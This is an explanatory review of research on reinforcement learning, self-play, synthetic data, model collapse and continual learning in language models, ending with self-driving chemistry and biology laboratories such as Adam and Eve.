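*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but their base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

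With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning in answers to 25 rarely solved school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, raised the whole pass@k curve. They concluded that distillation could teach a model new methods of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning as then practised stayed within what the base model could already produce.

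### Longer training and more attempts

One reply was that the training runs had been too short. NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps and reported that it could solve problems its base model could not. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same company, found that ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps. The model's mathematics scores started improving again when the researchers raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512.

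Their explanation is that probabilities must add up to one, so when training raises the probability of the answers it sampled, correct answers it did not sample can become less likely. With hundreds of attempts, fewer correct answers go unsampled, and a group in which every attempt fails is less likely. At a 1% success rate, 512 attempts include at least one success more than 99% of the time.

Higher scores don't show that a model can solve new problems. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly with school-level competition problems on which open models failed 1,024 times in a row. Several models trained by reinforcement learning, including ProRL's, did poorly on it even with 1,024 attempts each. Success on this test would only suggest that a model can solve new problems, because a model with a one-in-1,024 chance per attempt fails 1,024 times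 in a row about 37% of the time.

### Why training loses solutions

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that a 7-billion-weight model had failed 256 times before training. The model became able to solve some of them early in training, but it could no longer solve a larger number of other problems.

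Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training set, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The proposed explanation is training on problems the model can already solve. If the model succeeds once in eight attempts at a problem, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, so more practice on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can still make the model favour one kind of solution.

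Chen, Zheng and colleagues then gave most of the weight to problems with no success in eight attempts. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves no training signal when every attempt fails, so they used a version that skips this step and gives each wrong answer a reward of −1. Making the usual mistakes less likely leaves more probability for all other answers. Pass@256 then matched or slightly exceeded the base model's on three benchmarks, and on AIME 2025 it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30.

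Lost solutions may also be easier to recover than pass@k suggests. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used Countdown, a number game in which a computer can list every valid solution. A player might have to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example with 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

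Most of the change was in how the model started. It completed solutions with certain opening moves only 1.8% of the time. When Zhou and Li supplied one of those openings, such as "4 ×", the rate rose to 21.2%, compared with 11.3% for the step-50 model given the same help. Training had improved the model's arithmetic but narrowed its choice of first move. Mixing some of the step-50 weights back into the later layers increased the variety of solutions by 37% without reducing pass@1.

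### The evidence by late 2026

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including the second version of ProRL. Yang compared each model with its starting model and split the change in pass@1 into three parts. *Finishing* means answering within the length limit, *reliability* means being right once finished, and *reach* means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong each time. To allow for luck, Yang subtracted the problems that only the starting model solved.

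With tight length limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Where the starting model already had enough room to finish, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and just five held up after further attempts and a close reading. In one group of 121 cases, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts.

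These starting models had already learned long reasoning, mostly from stronger models, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. Eight attempts are also too few to show which problems a model could never solve. Still, the result fits the earlier pass@k studies, and it shows that part of a typical benchmark gain comes from writing shorter answers.

Studies of the networks' internal workings have reached different results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features (patterns of activity linked to reasoning) that were near zero early in training and clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers the network gave, but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Both findings can be true, since a network could learn a new behavior, such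 as checking its work, without changing how it represents errors.

Outside help can more clearly extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned models on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the weaker models' ability, then trained them with GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. This supports Yue and colleagues' view of distillation, because the new methods came from the stronger model.

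For open models of this size, then, standard reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability. It also enables them to solve some new problems, and how many depends on the number of attempts the model makes and which problems it trains on. The studies don't establish whether the same is true of the much larger systems that proved new theorems in 2026. The distinction between greater reliability and new ability also matters less in practice when successes are very rare. If a base model would find a proof once in a billion attempts, training that raises the rate to one in a hundred makes it practical to find that proof for the first time.

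### SE-Bench: learning a new vocabulary

Reasoning can improve when training reweights what a model already does, but a new fact has to come from outside the model. In *SE-BENCH*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could store new facts in their weights. They gave meaningless names to 268 functions from NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, and rewrote the manual to match. The function that computes an average, for example, became "kocito". The programming tasks are easy, but they can't be solved without knowing the new names. Models could read the manual during the training phase but not in the final test.

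The table shows results for a model with 8 billion weights. The memory methods save lessons from earlier tasks as text, without changing the weights.

| Method | Tasks needing one function | Tasks needing several |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero (self-play with reinforcement learning) | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on tasks the model wrote itself | 22.5% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuning on tasks that other models wrote and checked | 39.6% | 11.6% |
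| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 54.4% | 17.9% |
| ACE (memory) | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Expel (memory) | 47.1% | 15.5% |

The model wrote its solutions with the manual in the prompt. Fine-tuning on those solutions worked only if the manual was then removed from the prompt, so that the model had to recall the names from its weights. When the manual stayed in the prompt during training, the score was zero.

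To find out why reinforcement learning failed, Yuan and colleagues started with a version that closely resembled fine-tuning. It rewarded right answers, ignored wrong ones and had no clip, and it scored 51.0% on the single-function tasks. Adding the clip reduced the score to zero, and so did replacing the rewards with GRPO's positive and negative advantages. The clip prevents learning because it limits relative increases in probability, and a nonsense name starts with almost no probability and needs a huge relative increase. They suggest that negative advantages erase new associations before they become established, but they did not test this directly.

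They ran these experiments on the prepared tasks, not on Absolute Zero itself. But the 22.5% shows that a model can write tasks good enough to learn from, so its self-generated data can't be the whole problem. Despite the zero, reinforcement learning was useful here when applied to the fine-tuned model, raising its score from 39.6% to 54.4%. It again improved how the model used the knowledge it already had. In samples of 100 failures, the share caused by invented features of the library's data arrays fell from 37% to 10%, but misremembered function names did not become much less common.

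### Why deployed models keep their weights frozen

In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects that a large language model talks to people all day but "the weights never change". Developers have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. They test one set of weights before a release, and the results would no longer apply if the weights kept changing. A user could also teach a shared model something false or harmful, which would then affect everyone else.

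Giving each user a separate copy of the model would contain the damage but take a lot of storage. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million copies would need 16 petabytes. Storing only a small set of add-on weights for each user would take much less space, but each set would still need testing.

Memory avoids these problems and can work well. In SE-Bench, Expel's notes worked better than fine-tuning alone. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, scored 28.2% on single-function tasks with the notes and 21.9% after fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Notes suit names, preferences and project conventions, and they take effect immediately.

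The quality of the notes matters greatly, as the gap between Expel and ACE shows. The system also has to find the right note at the right time, and every note it loads takes up context and computing time. Skills are harder to store in notes. A note that says "check each step" helps only a model that can already recognise a bad step. R1-Zero improved at this kind of checking through thousands of updates to its weights.

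Sutton does not accept memory as a substitute for learning that changes a model's weights, although Gao and colleagues' definition of a policy would include saved notes.

### Continual learning and forgetting

Continual learning means updating a system throughout its use, without a separate training phase. In neural networks the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where learning one task damages the ability to do another. This can happen because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. For example, training a model only on medical questions can change weights it also uses to translate French, and the damage would not show up in the medical data.

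The usual protection against forgetting is to mix old kinds of material with the new. DeepSeek added general text to R1's filtered reasoning, which helped restore general abilities, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. This works for a planned training run, but it is harder for an agent that learns from whatever happens next, because the agent would have to keep or recreate examples of everything it should still be able to do. Zhou and Li's results suggest that some apparent forgetting is reversible, since their model could still finish solutions it no longer started, but they studied one small game in detail.

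Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build agents that keep learning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they want such an agent to run on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton's objection to synthetic data rests on the same argument.

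According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. It regularly resets a few little-used units in the network. Published experiments with the algorithm mainly addressed a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. They also used networks much smaller than the trillion-weight agent Oak Lab aims to build.

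For now, most developers update a model's weights in batches. They collect results from use and from training environments, train a new version, test it and release it. A lesson from one customer's task may therefore take months to reach the weights.

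## Why some loops keep improving and others degrade

One objection to learning from test results applies however a system stores them. If a model wrote both the exercises and the answers, everything in them was already in the model, so training on them should teach it nothing. Information theory makes this objection precise.

### The argument that a loop can learn nothing new

Let W be the facts about the world, D a model's training data, and S the synthetic data the model then writes. The mutual information I(W; D) is the average number of bits by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about W. If a program computes S from D, and any random numbers it uses are unrelated to W, then I(W; S) can't exceed I(W; D), by the data-processing inequality.

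1. All the information a model has about the world came from its training data.
2. The model writes synthetic data using only its weights and random numbers.
3. By the inequality, the synthetic data contains no more information about the world than the training data did.
4. A model that learns only from that synthetic data can't have more information about the world either.

For example, a model might have no data on whether it rained in a certain town yesterday. It could write a thousand weather reports, half of them reporting rain, and train on them all. Its uncertainty about whether it rained would still be one bit, the same as for a coin toss.

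The inequality is a theorem, so critics of the argument have to dispute its premises or its relevance. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts the inequality and adds that observation, intervention or independent verification can supply new information. A loop with any of these does not satisfy step 2.

A verifier's pass or fail is one such input. If an attempt passes with probability p, the result carries at most

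−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is 1 bit when p is 1/2, 0.54 bits when p is 1/8 and 0.08 bits when p is 1/100. A leaky test supplies less information about which answers are right. These bits add up over millions of attempts, but they aren't always information about the world. Nobody could have worked out an alloy's measured strength from the model's weights, whereas Lean's acceptance of a proof follows from rules that people could write down beforehand.

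Documents can also bring in outside information. In *SCOPE* (2026), a Challenger and a Judge read a document that the Solver does not see. The Challenger writes a question q from the document d, and the Judge writes the grading criteria G. The new information available to the Solver is

I(G; d | q) = H(G | q) − H(G | q, d),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose the question asks when a bridge opened, and eight years are equally likely from the question alone. The uncertainty is 3 bits, and reading the document reduces it to zero, so the exercise exposes 3 bits. If the question itself gave the year, it would expose none. The Solver has to close the gap by searching for the information.

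### What computation adds

AlphaZero is a harder case for the argument. The game's rules and the training algorithm take up little space, and AlphaZero learned from no human games, but the finished network is large and plays better than any person. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that classical information theory seems to imply that such a network learned almost nothing. They trace the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect play from the rules, and so would learn nothing new from the network.

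Factoring shows the difference on a small scale. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so someone who has the number gains no information, in the classical sense, from being told the factors. Finding them still takes work, whereas multiplying 83 by 97 takes one step. A model can therefore start with the two primes, multiply them, and write the exercise "factor 8,051" with the right answer, even if it could not have solved the exercise. Training on many such exercises may teach it a method for solving them.

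Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity for what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Among all the programs P that can run within the limit, they look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits still needed to describe the data X, given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is what remains unpredictable. A file that repeats one line scores low on both. A list of random passwords has a lot of unpredictable content but almost no epiplexity, because there is no pattern to learn. The code of a complicated algorithm has more epiplexity than either. Finzi and colleagues roughly estimate epiplexity by training a network on the data and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final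 loss.

Epiplexity can increase through computation alone. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which concerns a different quantity. As Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, epiplexity doesn't show whether the structure it measures is useful for a particular task. A model could learn a great deal in a loop about patterns that are useless outside it.

The objection therefore holds for facts found in neither the training data nor the loop's tests, but not for skills that a model could in principle work out. Those skills include everything AlphaZero learned about Go beyond the rules.

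### Model collapse

The inequality sets an upper limit, but a loop can also lose information it started with. Suppose someone measures the heights of 10 people and fits a normal distribution using their mean and variance. A program then draws 10 new heights from that distribution, fits a second distribution to them, and so on. On average, a sample of n values has (1 − 1/n) times the variance of its source, because the values lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With 10 values, each generation keeps about 90% of the variance.

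The fitted variance shrinks more slowly if each generation adds its 10 new values to all the earlier ones, including the original measurements. In generation t, the variance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/(10t²), because the new values make up a shrinking share of the pool.

| Generation | Variance left if new data replaces old | Variance left if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
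| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 10 | 35% | 85% |
| 20 | 12% | 85% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 85% |

The right-hand column never falls below 84%, however long the process runs. In the replacement case, dividing by 9 instead of 10 when computing the variance would correct the average, but the variance in a typical run would still drift towards zero.

Rare items disappear first. A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 words. If a model copies the frequencies in that sample, it gives the missing word a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back.

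Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text produced by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original data in the training mix, the damage was minor.

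Gerstgrasser and colleagues' *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, compared replacing the original data with synthetic data and adding synthetic data to it. In a simple mathematical model, the error grew with every generation when the data was replaced, but stayed below about 1.64 times its first-generation value when the data accumulated. The paper's experiments with language and image models also supported keeping the old data. Shumailov and colleagues' warning therefore applies to one way of using synthetic data, and developers can avoid much of the harm by keeping the original data.

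These experiments used unfiltered output. A loop with a verifier discards many mistakes, so it need not degrade in the same way, but it can still lose variety by repeatedly selecting the same kind of successful output.

### Pretraining on programs instead of text

Most self-play with language models starts from a network already trained on a great deal of human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead started two networks from random weights and trained neither on natural data.

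The *generator* writes short programs. A *universal machine*, which can in principle carry out any computation, runs them. The *learner* then trains to predict the programs' output one byte at a time, much as a language model predicts text.

The programs use a variant of Brainf*ck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Its eight instructions move between memory cells, add or subtract one, repeat a passage, and read or write a byte. For example, the program "+[.++]" adds one to an empty cell, then repeatedly writes the cell's value and adds two, which outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Cowsik and colleagues added ten shorthand instructions for common combinations. Every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a syntax error. The read instruction supplies a random byte, so a program can also produce varied output.

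Each round of training has four steps.

1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds some from earlier rounds and some edited versions of programs that earned high rewards.
2. The machine runs them all, with limits on time and memory.
3. The learner takes one training step on the outputs.
4. Each program receives a reward, and the generator becomes more likely to write programs like those with high rewards.

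Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict. But when a program copies random bytes, its output is as hard to predict as possible, and the learner gains nothing from it. Absolute Zero filters out programs with random output, but Cowsik and colleagues' system allows them, so its reward has to distinguish useful difficulty from noise.

The solution was to compare each program's effect on the learner with what the learner had already managed to learn. A program's output has a gradient g, which gives the direction and strength of its pull on the learner's weights. The reward is

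r = |g · P(θ_half − θ_now)|,

where θ_now is the learner's current weights, θ_half is its weights halfway through the training so far, and P is a set of scaling factors. The dot means that corresponding entries are multiplied and the results added.

Suppose there are only two weights and no scaling, and the first weight has moved by 4 since the halfway point while the second has not moved. A program with a gradient of (2, 0) scores 8. Random output with a gradient of (0, 5) scores 0, and output that the learner already predicts well, with a gradient of (0.1, 0), scores 0.4. The idea is that weight changes from reusable patterns add up over many rounds, whereas those from random output cancel out. CompassPlay makes a similar comparison in theorem proving, but uses a verified proof as its reference. A drawback of using the learner's own history is that a useful new pattern may score low if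 it pushes the weights in a direction unlike their past movement.

The table shows how well models with a million weights predicted natural data under different rewards. The figures are in bits per byte, so lower is better, and guessing uniformly among all 256 byte values would score 8.

| Reward | Text | Melodies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 5.34 | 2.20 | 5.96 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 3.26 | 7.14 |
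| Measured drop in the learner's loss after an update | 7.40 | 4.14 | 7.59 |
| None: random programs, no generator | 7.75 | 7.09 | 7.83 |
| Gradient alignment with the sign reversed | 10.62 | 11.00 | 10.59 |

Gradient alignment clearly helps, but other parts of the method, perhaps the reuse and editing of old programs, must account for some of the gain. When rewards were shuffled, breaking the link between a program and its reward, the method still kept about three quarters of its improvement over random programs on text, but little more than a third on images. Cowsik and colleagues chose gradient alignment after trying several possibilities at small scale.

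### Gains on data that the learner never saw

Cowsik and colleagues then trained larger models and measured how their predictions of natural data improved with computing power. They fitted the loss L to a power law,

L = E + A · C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computing, E is a floor that more computing can't lower, and A and α are constants. For text, α was 0.123, which means that ten times as much computing removed about a quarter of the loss above the floor. The same kind of curve fitted images, speech, melodies, computer code and formal mathematics. Published exponents for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. For C code, self-play had the lower exponent, at 0.116 compared with 0.17.

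The exponent describes the rate of improvement, not the quality of the predictions. A score of 5.34 bits per byte on text is far better than chance but much worse than an ordinary language model's score of about one.

To find out how much the generator contributed, Cowsik and colleagues compared it with a fixed program prior, which picks instructions at random until it picks the end marker and so produces short programs more often. The prior can produce every program the generator can, but it improved much more slowly as computing power increased. Among 164 million random programs, the only recognisable mathematical sequences were arithmetic ones such as 1, 3, 5, 7. By round 512, the generator had also found programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. At the same rate of 1,024 new programs per round, random sampling would probably need more than 53,000 rounds to find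 any one of these families.

Another baseline was trained on strings from random grammars, which have nested structures like those of language. It did better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech. So a designer who knows what the data will look like can still provide better practice material than this loop does.

The loop kept producing useful material throughout the experiment. Cowsik and colleagues collected programs from successive stages of the generator's training and trained a new small learner on each collection. Collections that extended to later stages had higher epiplexity, and the learners trained on them predicted text, sound and images better.

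The learner also acquired some general skills. Given enough examples in its context, it could reverse strings and look up items in a list with almost perfect accuracy, without any change to its weights. When adding two numbers, it first predicted the most common bytes, then began copying bytes from the examples. It got the low-order half of the binary sum right after about four examples, and the other half by eight. Models trained on random programs showed little sign of learning from examples in their context.

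Self-play can also prepare a model for ordinary training. A model that started from the self-play weights finished training on 320 million bytes of audio data, while one that started from random weights took 496 million. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The gap in accuracy had narrowed considerably by the end of training, and these figures don't include the computation used for self-play.

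All the models had fewer than 25 million weights and could read at most 4,096 bytes at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues in systems thousands of times larger. Natural data also had a small influence, because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which gave the best predictions on samples of web text and DNA. "Zero data" therefore means only that the networks' weights never learned directly from natural data.

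### Universal structure and contingent facts

A learner that has seen only program outputs can get better at predicting English because both contain repetition, nesting and sequences that follow a rule. Cowsik and colleagues call such patterns *universal structure* and distinguish them from *contingent information*, which depends on how a particular world happens to be. For example, no amount of practice with programs would teach the learner that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

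They express the distinction by splitting one term of a standard formula for how a model's loss depends on its size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

Here N is the number of weights, D_c is the effective amount of contingent information, D_u is the effective amount of universal structure, and the remaining letters are constants to fit. Self-play increases D_u while D_c stays fixed. The loss can then keep falling, but not as low as it could for a model with natural data. Training on human text increases D_c and D_u together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

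The formula explains the pattern of results but does not prove that the split is real. Nobody measured D_c or D_u directly, and the predicted power law also depends on assuming that self-play generates universal structure at a power-law rate. The similarity between the exponents for self-play and ordinary training suggests that much of what models gain from more text is universal structure. Cowsik and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously, with good reason, because some of the exponents differ widely.

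The split also makes the no-new-information argument easier to apply. Computation can supply universal structure, but contingent facts have to come from documents, measurements, people or other contact with the world. Many useful abilities require both. A doctor needs general reasoning skill and facts about which drugs work.

### When the questions start to repeat

Loops that start from a pretrained model often stall within a few rounds, commonly because the exercises become too similar. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero for longer than its original three rounds. The average mathematics score of the 4-billion-weight model fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to its starting score of 42.6. The 8-billion-weight model's score fell less, from a peak of about 54.7 to 53.1.

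R-Zero penalises repetition, and the penalty fell during training, so the questions seemed to be becoming more varied. Li and colleagues call this a "diversity illusion" and found two causes. The penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the Challenger can return to questions from earlier rounds. It also compares their wording, which can change while the mathematics stays the same.

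- A farm has 10 chickens and rabbits with 28 legs in total. How many are rabbits?
- A car park has 10 motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels in total. How many are cars?

The two questions share few important words, but both lead to x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28, and both have the answer 4, so a Solver that has mastered the farm question learns little from the car park question.

R-Diverse therefore compares methods of solution. A coding model turns each question into a Python function with neutral variable names, and another network converts the function into a list of numbers that can be compared with others. The system keeps these lists from every round. If m is a new question's highest similarity to any earlier question and a is its average similarity to all of them, the penalty is

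½ max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ max(0, a − 0.25).

A question with m = 0.9 and a = 0.35 would lose 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The reward for difficulty is at most 0.5 in this version, so even a question of ideal difficulty would lose half of that reward. Also, 30% of the Solver's training questions come from earlier rounds, which helps it keep old skills.

With these changes, the smaller model improved in every round and reached a score of 52.6 after the fifth. The score dropped to 49.6 without the memory-based part of the method, including the old questions, and to 50.5 when the method went back to comparing wording. The language model GPT-4o also judged whether new questions were equivalent to earlier ones. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero but fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse.

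These results are good evidence that repetition caused much of R-Zero's decline, since reducing it turned the decline into a gain. But GPT-4o still classified more than half of R-Diverse's questions as duplicates, and five rounds are too few to show that the improvement would last. The method also depends on converting questions into code, which works for mathematics but might not for history or fiction.

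The loss of variety in questions is related to the narrowing of solutions that lowers pass@k. The two problems need different remedies because a system can generate a thousand different questions and still learn only one way to answer each.

### More data without more to learn

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues more generally that a loop keeps improving only if the amount of learnable information in its data keeps growing. The paper uses epiplexity to estimate that amount. Difficulty is a poor substitute because a proposer could make each exercise harder without requiring a new method, for example by asking for the product of longer and longer numbers.

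They recommend three changes to existing loops.

- *The proposer and verifier should improve along with the solver.* Otherwise a better solver soon exhausts the problems they can write and the distinctions they can make.
- *The model's capacity should grow.* It may need more weights to store new patterns, or more computing time per problem to follow longer arguments.
- *The system should look for outside information.* It could use the solver's failures to decide which documents to retrieve, then write exercises that depend on them.

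To test their diagnosis, Liu, Qi and colleagues measured the epiplexity, or learnable information, of exercises like those in Absolute Zero. Exercises that required the solver to write a program contained the most. During self-play, the amount fluctuated sharply instead of growing. Larger solvers extracted more from the same data up to a certain size, beyond which the measured amount fell. The researchers attribute this fall to memorisation. Making the solver larger may therefore not be enough on its own to sustain improvement.

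These small experiments support the claim that current loops don't reliably produce more learnable information. They don't test the three recommendations together or show that all three are necessary. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity is a new measure without wide validation, and that some learnable information may be useless for the task at hand. In the pretraining experiment, epiplexity grew as the generator trained, so self-play does not inevitably make it fluctuate. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which design choice explains their different results.

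*J-Zero* kept improving for longer by training its judge, which supports the first recommendation. SPADE gained variety by drawing on documents, which supports the third. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that without grounding in documents, a model can't set itself challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors. But whether a loop needs outside information depends on the task. AlphaGo Zero needed no documents, because the rules of Go already determined everything it had to learn.

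### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed think developers are wrong to turn to synthetic data, a move Sutton called "just a big mistake" in the Sequoia Capital interview. Their case starts from the *big world hypothesis*, the idea behind Oak Lab that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents with minds of their own. Any simulator is also far smaller than the world, so it will leave out things that matter, such as the wear in a particular robot's motors.

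Javed also argued that synthetic data depends on people. A program can easily produce data that makes a model worse, so someone has to decide which data is good. Javed asked who would generate the good data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on vacation. A drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, could learn from its own flights, but to train it on synthetic data, a company would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it.

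The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had built those simulators and had presumably corrected them whenever the cars behaved differently on real roads. Javed would rather have the agent build its own simulator and correct it from experience. Both researchers want agents to plan with an internal model of the world, so the objection is to simulators that only people can correct.

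Self-play pretraining directly tests the claim that people must choose the data. Its generator found useful programs without a person judging any of them, and later programs were better training material than earlier ones. This partly answers Javed's vacation question, because the loop could have continued without the engineers. But the engineers had designed the reward and used natural data to choose the settings, and the models were tiny.

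Sutton's point that a little program creates only a little world needs a similar qualification. Finzi and colleagues cite Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules determine whether each square of a grid is on or off. Shapes emerge that move across the grid and collide in predictable ways, and an observer with limited computing power can learn about these shapes in addition to the rules. Small programs can therefore contain a great deal to learn. But they don't contain the wear in a robot's motors or what an investor is thinking, another of Sutton's examples. The results from self-play give no reason to think that a model could learn such contingent facts without observing the world.

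The hypothesis is most persuasive for physical and social tasks, where contingent facts matter a lot and keep changing. It is much weaker for mathematics and games, where a short list of rules can describe the relevant world. A finite agent can keep improving in these domains for a long time without new observations, although it will never learn everything.

In SPADE, a model writes its own environments and learns in them, which is close to one part of what Javed proposes. But nothing in the loop compares those environments with the real world, so one with the wrong physics could remain in use as long as it was solvable and suitably difficult. To correct it, the system would have to act outside its simulation and measure what happened.

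## Closed loops in laboratories and robots

*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes self-driving laboratories as platforms that design, carry out and analyse experiments with minimal human input. Because these laboratories act on real materials and measure what happens, they can correct mistakes that a simulation would repeat. But each test takes time, uses up materials and may measure the wrong thing.

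### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a laboratory is looking for the yeast gene that encodes a certain enzyme.

1. *Hypothesis.* The software lists three candidate genes, A, B and C, and gives each a probability of 1/3.
2. *Choice of experiment.* It selects a strain of yeast that lacks gene A. If A is the right gene, the strain has a 90% chance of growing slowly. Otherwise the chance is 10%.
3. *Execution.* A robot pipettes the strain and its nutrients into the wells of a plastic plate and moves the plate to an incubator.
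4. *Measurement.* An instrument records how cloudy each well becomes, which shows how much the yeast has grown.
5. *Revised model.* The strain grows slowly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82%, and B and C fall to 9% each.

The loop is closed because the new probabilities affect which strain the software tests next. It might repeat the test on A, since a faulty well could also explain one slow culture.

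### Choosing the next experiment

Many laboratories look for the best recipe instead of the true hypothesis, and the older way to choose the next recipe is *Bayesian optimisation*. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts a result μ for every untried recipe, along with the uncertainty σ of that prediction. One common rule picks the recipe with the highest value of

μ + κσ,

where a person sets κ. Suppose κ is 2. The model predicts a yield of 70% at 60 °C, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and 62% at 90 °C, with an uncertainty of 10. The scores are 74 and 82, so the laboratory tries 90 °C even though the model expects less there. If the yield turns out to be 55%, the model lowers its predictions for similar temperatures, and the search moves elsewhere.

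This method works well with few experiments, but people have to specify the ingredients, their permitted ranges and the quantity to maximise. A language-model agent can draw on published research before the first result arrives, propose an unlisted ingredient, write its own analysis code and suggest why a run failed. Much of what it contributes therefore comes from human data. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) attributes much of a laboratory's autonomy to other components, such as reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments and error-handling software.

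The agent's role can be narrow. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent chose and interpreted measurements in a search for the best oxidant for making a dye. People set the limits of the search, and the system required authorisation for any operation that would change the equipment's state. The agent's ranking of the oxidants matched a conventional script's, and chemists confirmed its readings.

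### Adam and the A-Lab

Ross King's research group built Adam, a robot scientist, and reported its main results in 2009. Adam looked for the genes behind enzymes that researchers thought yeast had but had not matched to a gene. *Genesis* (2024), a later paper from the group, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Adam's successor, Eve, searched for drugs and found that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in a malaria parasite.

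*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the conclusions of such systems depend on the assay (the laboratory test) and the search space that people supply. Adam could discover what a gene does but could not decide that a different organism would be more interesting. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that King's group has since added language models to Eve. The new system proposes and tests hypotheses about yeast, using the organism's genome, its metabolism and earlier studies as input. People still define the research priorities and interpret the wider significance of the results.

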